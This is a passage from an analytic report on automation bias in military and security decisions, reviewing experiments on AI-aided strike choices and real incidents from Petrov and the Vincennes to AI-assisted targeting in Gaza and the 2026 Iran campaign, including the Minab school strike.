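The moral trials also have no agreed right answer. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers first sorted 128 scenarios by moral difficulty. Five others then said whether they would attack in the 55 hardest, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one said yes. These experts chose to attack only 20% of the time. If the 2025 experiment used the same scenarios, as the matching numbers of scenarios of each type suggest, its participants chose to attack about three times as often as the experts. An AI that made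 them attack less often might have brought them closer to expert opinion, even if they followed it without much thought.

### Feeling less responsible

In the 2025 experiment, participants saw the outcome of each decision and then rated how responsible they felt for it, from −100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully").

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without the AI | 75.2 |
| With the AI | 69.1 |
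| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small for a 200-point scale, and people still felt largely responsible in every condition. The deadline mattered most in the moral trials, where the average fell from 73.8 to 70.3. Salatino and colleagues take the deadline's effect as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. A simpler explanation is that people feel less responsible for a choice they had no time to think about, whether or not an AI was involved.

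In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants again felt less responsible with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI made a mistake. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* compared two AIs that behaved differently, and people reported less responsibility with both. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, rose in the morally difficult situations. The responsibility people report may therefore differ from how much control they feel.

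*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the aid removes options. The 274 online participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose an action whenever it got into trouble. A simulated AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions and never removed the correct one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

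People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. One real alternative was apparently enough to keep people feeling responsible. The one-action group could also reject the action, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone. An operator who can only approve or reject a proposed strike is in a somewhat better position, since holding fire is often sensible.

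The way people talk about an AI may also affect whom they blame. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor that compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" with phrases that presented the AI as a tool. The wording changed how people assigned responsibility for harm, though less among those familiar with such systems.

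None of these experiments shows that feeling less responsible makes people decide worse. In the 2025 drone experiment, participants felt less responsible, but the rate of attacks did not detectably change. In the delivery experiment, the participants who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the AI had left them only the right option.

### A rifle, a camera and a label

The Australian experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put trainee officers in the role of a gunner who uses a remote weapon to protect a patrol from 500 metres away. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 of 24 filmed scenes, which lasted about 20 seconds each. In half the scenes, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a stranger walked past the patrol with a gun or a phone. The screen showed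 correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The experimenters added the labels themselves to imitate a commercial system called Athena AI.

The first 54 trainees watched clear footage in August 2024, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested 27 other trainees in September. The labels still had no significant effect. The table shows how often the trainees made the correct decision.

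| Footage | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that the scenes were fairly simple and the trainees trusted their own eyes. That worked for the guns and phones, which most trainees identified correctly, but it misled them about the camera, which had an unusual shape. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that, given an incorrect label, 68% of trainees would shoot a person in military clothing holding the camera in clear footage, and 80% would do so in blurred footage. Trainees also stayed confident in their wrong decisions.

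The researchers describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates. The trainees rarely failed to shoot an armed person, and their typical mistake was to shoot an unarmed one. A correct label could have helped them avoid that mistake, but they made little use of it.

The trainees had good reason to ignore the labels, though. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. By design, half of the labels were wrong, so they carried no information about whether a person was armed, and an ideal operator would have ignored them too. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the same trainees would use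 a good detector.

#### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

When a result is not statistically significant, chance could explain the observed difference. A real difference may still exist, and a small experiment can easily miss even a large one.

The effect of correct labels is very uncertain for the blurred scenes with the rifle and camera. Compared with the average of all three label conditions, correct labels raised the log odds of a correct decision by an estimated 0.14, with a standard error of 0.30. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% range from −0.45 to 0.73, which means that correct labels could have multiplied the odds by anything from 0.64 to 2.07. For trainees who are right 70% of the time on average, accuracy with correct labels could be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The experiment therefore can't rule out an improvement large enough to save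 many lives or a decline large enough to be disastrous.

Chance can produce large differences in a group of 27 trainees, as other estimates from the blurred footage show. For a rifle-holder in military clothing, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87% with an incorrect label and about 70% with no label. This difference is more likely to be noise than a sign that wrong labels helped. Halving the range of uncertainty would take about four times as many trainees.

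Dobos and colleagues warn that it would be hasty to conclude that such labels have no effect in real battles, but their experiments show that people don't always follow an AI just because it is there.

### Random advice from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people relied much more on equally useless advice. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each for 0.65 seconds. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

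The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it was scripted to disagree with the participant on half of the 12 trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

| | 135 students | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
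| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. The students followed a life-sized robot and a projected image of it about equally, and the online participants changed their answers 65% of the time even for a plain machine that communicated through a text box.

So much disagreement was only weak evidence that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have concluded this from it. If a robot is right 90% of the time and a person 72%, they will disagree on about a third of the trials, or four out of 12. By chance, they would disagree on six or more in about one session in six. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and that belief gave them good reason to switch. The belief was mistaken, but they had almost no way to test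 it during the task.

Participants had no time limit, so the experiment models poor evidence more than haste and does not show what a deadline would do. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in them initially. Among the students, initial confidence was 49 out of 100 for those who changed their answers and 66 for those who kept them.

The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show that people deferred to the robot because it was an AI. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers, using 62 American military cadets who had worked with one or the other for three months. In an imaginary war, the cadets had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their decision. When the adviser then recommended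 protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their decision changed it again. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their decision simply because they were asked again. Still, the cadets seemed about as open to advice from a person as from a machine.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether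 the suggestion was right.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They estimate from their model that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions, people further up after 25%, and people at the top after 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

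These rates are much lower than Holbrook's partly because they count every suggestion, including those that matched the participant's own answer. If a suggestion is right at random half of the time, it will contradict the participant in half of the rounds. The average rate of 23% across all advisers could therefore mean that people gave way in up to 46% of disagreements, which is closer to the 58% of Holbrook's students.

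Half of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a sign of bias. The better evidence that knowledge of AI helps comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among those of them who knew least about AI, about half of the changes that followed a disagreement corrected an error and half introduced one. Among those who knew most, nearly 70% were corrections.

The top of the curve is based on very few people. The average score on the index was 0.23, and the highest was 0.86, more than four standard deviations above the average. The study also didn't randomly assign knowledge of AI, so some other trait of well-informed people may explain the difference.

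Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people learn about AI and gain experience with it. If the curve is right, that depends on where they start, because someone who knows nothing about AI would at first become more likely to follow it as they learned a little.

In this experiment's harder rounds, people changed their answers after a larger share of the AI's suggestions, an increase of about 3.5 percentage points. The shorter deadline could be responsible, but its effect can't be isolated because those rounds also had better-hidden aircraft and always came last.

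### Seeing the aid's mistake

The labels, the robot and the aircraft adviser were each correct about half the time, so people had no good reason to follow any of them. But people treated the three very differently from one another.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check the advice against | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Film of the person and object | No significant effect |
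| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | Memory of a symbol | Changed 58% and 67% of answers the robot disputed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | A brief look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft | Changed answers after 23% of suggestions |

The studies differ most clearly in how much evidence people had of their own. The Australian trainees could look at the object and the label together. Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory, and the photograph in front of them no longer contained the answer. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had little more to go on, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5.

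Because the trainees could see the object, they could also catch the aid's mistakes, and they often stopped trusting it after a single one. Holbrook's robot was wrong just as often, but its errors were never visible. The blurred Australian footage should have reduced this difference, and the trainees who watched it did say more often that the labels had affected them. Their decisions did not clearly show this effect, perhaps because so few trainees watched the blurred footage.

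Military training is a less convincing explanation. Trainee officers in Australia ignored the labels, but *Split-Second Decisions* found that cadets and officers followed bad advice, and about half of Tossell's cadets changed their minds after a single recommendation. The Australian trainees were also warned about the labels, though a similar warning that Holbrook's robot gave about itself had little effect. No experiment has separately varied the clarity of the image, the visibility of the aid's errors and the participants' training, so this account fits the results but remains untested.

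### Pretend weapons

All of these participants knew that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the decision feel serious by showing pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. This seems to have partly worked, because participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". But reluctance to press a key in a laboratory is much weaker than the fear of killing a child.

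This is a particular problem for research on moral buffering. If people defer to an aid to protect themselves from guilt, an experiment that gives them nothing to feel guilty about will tend to miss this behaviour. After a real death, the effect on felt responsibility could be much larger than the six points in the Belgian experiment, or it could disappear because the operator can think only of their own part in the death. Real operators may also face an inquiry, which could make them more careful or more reluctant to overrule a system their commanders have approved.

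Simulated scenes also tend to contain too many threats. Half of the strangers in the Australian scenes were armed and hostile, so shooting was the correct decision half the time. Most people a patrol meets are unarmed and not hostile, and a gunner who sees 200 harmless strangers for every attacker may respond differently to the word "rifle". Several trainees complained that the enemy was always obvious and that the scenes dragged. The session took about 20 minutes, including the questionnaire, whereas a real gunner may watch an empty road for hours before having to decide in seconds.

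## What has happened in real operations?

No lives were at stake in the simulated force experiments, so the evidence on lethal decisions comes from real incidents that officials, journalists or the people involved reconstructed afterwards. Three of the best documented incidents happened before modern AI. The decision aids in those cases followed rules that engineers had written, but the people using them still had only minutes to decide whether to trust the output.

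### Five missiles on a warning system

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes, and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that to decide on a response. After about five minutes, Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

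Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Above all, he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because a country that fired only five would leave its enemy able to hit back.

That last reason is a one-cue heuristic, and the odds calculation used earlier for the gate shows why it was a good one. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would open with so few missiles, while 9 in 10 false alarms would show so few. Petrov's count would then have cut the odds of an attack, relative to a false alarm, by a factor of 90. These figures are invented, but the real ones would probably also have lowered the odds.

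The radar gave Petrov a weaker reason to doubt the warning. It could not detect a missile until the missile rose above the horizon, so the lack of a detection in the first few minutes meant very little. Petrov also admitted being unsure, and in interviews put the chance that the warning was real at about half. Most of what we know comes from those interviews, which Petrov gave many years later, knowing there had been no attack.

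### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

In the *Vincennes* case, the crew misread correct sensor data. The USS *Vincennes* was an American cruiser with Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them in the ship's control room. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military planes. About seven minutes later, the crew shot down the aircraft, which was Iran Air Flight 655. All 290 people on board died.

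The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry could compare what the crew said in those minutes with what the ship's computers recorded.

| | Recorded data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height shortly before firing | About 12,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
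| Direction | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked to F-14 fighters |

The false military signal probably came from another aircraft. Investigators thought an operator had left the device for querying transponders set to the airport area, where a military plane could have answered. It is harder to explain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. The inquiry pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. Others have suggested that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant plane that was descending. If so, someone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data on the distant plane instead of the airliner.

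Like the fire commanders Klein interviewed, the *Vincennes* crew seem to have relied on recognition, and they had good reasons to expect an attack. They were already in a battle, intelligence had warned of trouble around that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* the year before. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew seem to have interpreted later information to fit that label. The aircraft's steady climb should have made them reconsider, but they could see it only by comparing successive height readings on their displays while fighting the gunboats.

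The commander of a nearby American frigate, the USS *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and had judged it was not a threat. The deadline was similar, so time pressure alone can't explain the mistake, though the *Sides* was not in a gun battle.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them automatically and fires interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

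According to the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, Patriot classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery queried the plane for a friendly signal and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and believed they were the target. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

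Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that Patriot crews in these incidents trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This fits the usual description of automation bias, but the British inquiry describes a somewhat different problem. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had little information that could have contradicted the classification. With a minute left and no second source, following the aid was a reasonable shortcut if the aid was reliable. The crew did not know how poorly the aid's criteria separated real missiles from friendly planes.

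The F/A-18 shootdown happened differently. Patriot radars had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a command post told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The people involved thought they still had to decide whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were available.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had certainly or probably destroyed every one. Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, which was rare given that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. But real threats were rare too, as at the gate, so those two aircraft made up a large share of the eleven targets.

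### The crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. An AI gun detector made by Omnilert, whose software appeared in the opening example, flagged an empty crisp packet in the student's hand. Armed police arrived, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no weapon.

The model's mistake was an ordinary false alarm. People then had several chances to correct it, and one of them did:

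1. Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, thought it might show a gun, and forwarded it to the school district.
2. The district's safety staff reviewed it, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert.
3. The principal, who had also received the alert, did not realise that the safety staff had cancelled it, and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school.
4. That officer asked the local precinct for support.
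5. The arriving officers acted on a report of a person with a gun.

The correction was lost between the second and third steps. The alert had gone to several people at once, and not all of them acted on the cancellation. The police then received the report from a principal and a fellow officer, which probably made it more believable than an alert from a machine. Each person after the principal relied on the person before, so the mistake could continue even if none of them was biased towards AI.

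Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said its process had worked as intended. That is a fair description of the company's own part, which is meant to pass doubtful cases to the school quickly. The case also shows that a good review helps little when its result does not reach the person who calls the police. The district's staff needed only about two minutes for their review, and nothing in the published account suggests that more time to look at the picture would have changed the outcome.

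### Target lists in Gaza

An innocent person at Kenwood could show the police an empty packet. People on a list of bombing targets have no chance to show that they are innocent, so the checks before a strike matter much more.

Israel's military has publicly acknowledged using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said that people used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. These statements show that AI-supported systems greatly increased the supply of possible targets, but not how carefully people checked them.

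The allegations about checking come mainly from *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which published anonymous accounts by Israeli intelligence officers in 2023 and 2024. Amoroso and colleagues draw on this reporting. One source said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Another compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. According to the same reporting, Lavender at one point marked up to 37,000 people, and officers knew that about 10% of its markings were errors. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked in error, and a check that only confirmed the target was male would catch few of them.

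The Israeli military denied this description in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice would break the legal duty to take precautions before an attack, and that a commander who knowingly accepts a 10% error rate is virtually certain to strike people who are not lawful targets. Both conclusions assume that the reports are accurate, and the second also assumes that later checks don't remove the errors. Outsiders can't test either conclusion without the military's records. The reports agree in important respects, but they come from a small number of people, some of whom were presumably troubled by what they had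 done.

The alleged time pressure also differs from Petrov's. Amoroso and colleagues call it induced because it came from superiors who wanted more targets, whereas a missile's flight time is fixed. A person at home is not usually about to attack, so a commander could have allowed an hour for each check. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrides the system can expect personal blame, while one who follows it can blame the system.

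Talbert thinks that officers never seeing alternatives may be a more serious problem than officers giving too much weight to the AI's suggestion. An officer shown one proposed strike can approve or reject it, but can't compare it with other targets, or with waiting, unless somebody presents those options. Aids that filter camera feeds have the same weakness, but here it affects a list of decisions. Talbert treats the Gaza reports as an illustration and acknowledges that they are contested.

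### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

American officials have been much more open about their use of AI in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The main system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed routes and munitions.

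Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two timing figures must describe different parts of the work. He gave no figure for how long commanders spent deciding whether to approve a strike.

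In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds but humans would always decide what to shoot and when. By then, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, roughly 460 a day.

Accounts differ on how far AI proposed the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same output, since a "point of interest" that an officer approves becomes a target. How often officers rejected a point of interest is not public.

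### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed public account is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the explosions came. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

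The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported in March that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Target developers therefore thought the building was still part of a naval base.

Unlike the Patriot crew, the people preparing this strike were dealing with a building that had been in the same place for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that such targets usually come from lists built up over decades, and that people review them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The published accounts describe a series of points at which somebody could have corrected the entry:

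- Satellite images showed the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.
- An analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, but the note did not reach the people developing targets.
- A separate surveillance tool also picked up the change, and its findings never reached the targeting database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
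- The Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings.
- The final review before the strike, if it took place as usual, did not catch the error.

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN story by Cohen, reports that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If that is right, they treated an old record as current, which was under-reliance on a correct warning. It is unclear whether the warnings came from AI or from a simple date check.

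None of these accounts shows that an AI model chose the school or labelled it a military building. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the lists. Both reports date from March, well before any official findings, and rely on unnamed sources. Military officials also have an interest in protecting a system they are expanding. AI may have contributed less directly, for instance by speeding up planning and so making commanders less willing to stop and update old entries. Critics have alleged that the campaign in general relied too heavily on AI, but the public evidence about Minab does not establish this.

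Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system designed to check for such things, but a system that only plans strikes from the official database would have repeated the error faster. The surveillance tool illustrates this difference, because it detected the change and the school was still hit.

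The military has since tried to use AI for this kind of check. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and it still can't correct the official databases.

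The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* reports that Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike, and that he called the site an active Revolutionary Guard base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

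### Does targeting outpace checking?

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon usually answers, as Cooper did in March, that a human makes every final decision. Both statements can be true, because a person can formally approve a target without having time to examine it.

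Thorough checking of every target requires enough reviewers. If a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking them all takes 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could check all 1,000 in under six hours. The number of targets is therefore weak evidence of the quality of review unless the number of reviewers is also known. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers for the Iran campaign.

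The Pentagon appears to have reduced some of its staff for protecting civilians. A former official told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. Senator Mark Kelly said he understood that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. Neither account shows that a larger staff would have caught the Minab error, but updating those lists might have.

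Faster processing could also protect civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* sets out the argument that quicker and wider analysis helps commanders consider all the available information, as the laws of war require. If a machine sorts the information, people have more time left for judgement.

Suppose an analyst has an hour to prepare and review one target, and preparation takes 50 minutes, leaving 10 for review. If AI cuts preparation to 5 minutes, the analyst has 55 minutes for review. But if the analyst's superiors respond by asking for six targets in the hour, preparation takes 30 minutes in total and each review gets only 5, half as long as before. With these figures, review time per target increases only if the analyst handles fewer than four targets an hour. Faster preparation therefore gives analysts more time to check each target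 only when commanders choose to use the saved time that way. The ICRC notes that militaries want these systems largely to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties.

Amoroso and colleagues raise a further objection about nuclear warning. Even a very accurate AI could give a false alarm, and the consequences would be so terrible that people would have to verify each warning. Verification could use up all the time the AI had saved, especially if nobody can tell how it reached its answer. For example, if an AI detected a launch four minutes sooner but its warning took six more minutes to verify, a modern Petrov would have two minutes less to decide.

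Some decision aids could help without hurrying anyone. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes authorising fire during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to indicate that the enemy was approaching, but the fire wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks a system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but argues strongly against letting machines decide to kill. Such a system would have helped only if at least one feed contained contradictory information. If all the inputs were wrong in the same way about who was on the ridge, combining them faster would have made the platoon more confident but no more accurate.

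Talbert describes a small success for human checking in a training exercise. An AI monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a disguised role-player who left by a side door, and gave that feed a lower priority. When data from another sensor later suggested that the role-player had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The analyst had a reason to look again, access to the original footage and enough time to review it.

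### What cases can and can't show

Real cases can show that a failure is possible. Human review can fail to stop a false alert, as it did at Kenwood, and operators can get an inaccurate picture from an accurate sensor, as they did on the *Vincennes*. Cases also reveal steps that laboratory tasks leave out, such as a cancellation that the principal doesn't see. In most of the experiments described so far, one person both saw the advice and made the decision, so no correction had to be passed on to someone else.

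Hindsight makes the decisions harder to judge. Petrov is famous because the warning was false. If the United States had begun a real attack with five missiles, the same reasoning on the same evidence would look like a disastrous failure to believe a working alarm. The *Vincennes* captain's decision would look prudent if the aircraft had been an F-14 on an attack run. To judge such decisions fairly, investigators have to assess how good the evidence was at the time, which is difficult once they know which clues turned out to matter.

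Secrecy is a separate problem, because the people who hold the evidence are often those it might embarrass. According to Cohen, the military completed its first two assessments of the Minab strike within a week, but by early July leaders had not ordered the fuller intelligence review that would normally follow. Sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with those involved, including material that could have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. Until the investigators' evidence is public, the account of how warnings were missed at Minab rests largely on anonymous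 sources, some of whom may be defending their own agencies.

Even a complete account of Minab would not show how often such errors happen. Cooper's staff looked into 39 reported strikes on Iranian schools and health facilities and said that only Minab matched an American strike. If that is right, Minab is one known case among more than 13,000 targets. But the review covered only incidents that journalists had reported, at a time when Iran had shut down the internet and outside investigators could not reach the sites. Other errors, such as a strike on a warehouse wrongly listed as a barracks, might never be counted.

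The same gap makes it hard to judge the decision to bypass the alerts. Suppose a third of the 13,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and only one of those targets was actually a school. Bypassing the warning would then have led to a strike on a school once in about 4,300 cases, and officers who did it every day would nearly always have seen nothing go wrong. If 50 of the entries were badly out of date, the same habit would be far more dangerous, yet the public record could look the same. The published accounts also don't include the number of strikes that commanders called off in those weeks because a person or system detected a school in time.

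## Which displays and working procedures help under time pressure?

People in a hurry may drop time-consuming safeguards first, as the reported bypassing of warnings before the Minab strike suggests. A useful design therefore has to limit both over-reliance and under-reliance on the aid without taking much time.

A design can easily improve one of these at the expense of another. As with hurried checks, a design that helps operators catch an accurate aid's few mistakes can do more harm than good if it also makes them reject even a small share of its many correct outputs.

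### Judging before seeing the advice

If the guard has to press "gun" or "harmless" before the detector's label appears, the label can't influence that first judgement. If the label then differs from the guard's answer, the guard knows that one of the two is wrong and has a reason to look again. But guards can also anchor on their own answer and may stick to it despite good advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found signs of both effects. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs with a working AI that marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their answer and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its output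 from the start did only slightly better than those who answered first, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

Judging first did not take the radiologists longer, but in the alien puzzles it added about 14 seconds per alien when the clocks were running.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of holding back the AI's advice. Online participants had no deadline for deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. A working face-recognition model was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

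In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the model's answer with each pair or could press a key to see it. They pressed the key for only 27% of pairs when it was available. When the model was right, they did slightly worse with the key than with the answer always on the screen. When it was wrong, they did better on the pairs where they had not pressed the key. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two displays.

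The third experiment came closest to testing a judgement-first procedure. In it, 86 people gave their own answer, saw the model's answer only if it disagreed, and could then change their mind. The table compares results per 1,000 decisions for this procedure and for showing the advice alongside the photographs.

| | Advice shown with the photographs | Judgement first, advice only after a disagreement |
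|---|---|---|
| Rejected the model's correct answer | 56 | 40 |
| Saw the model's wrong answer and accepted it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the model's mistake unprompted and never saw its answer | – | 19 |
| Decided correctly | 923 | 932 |

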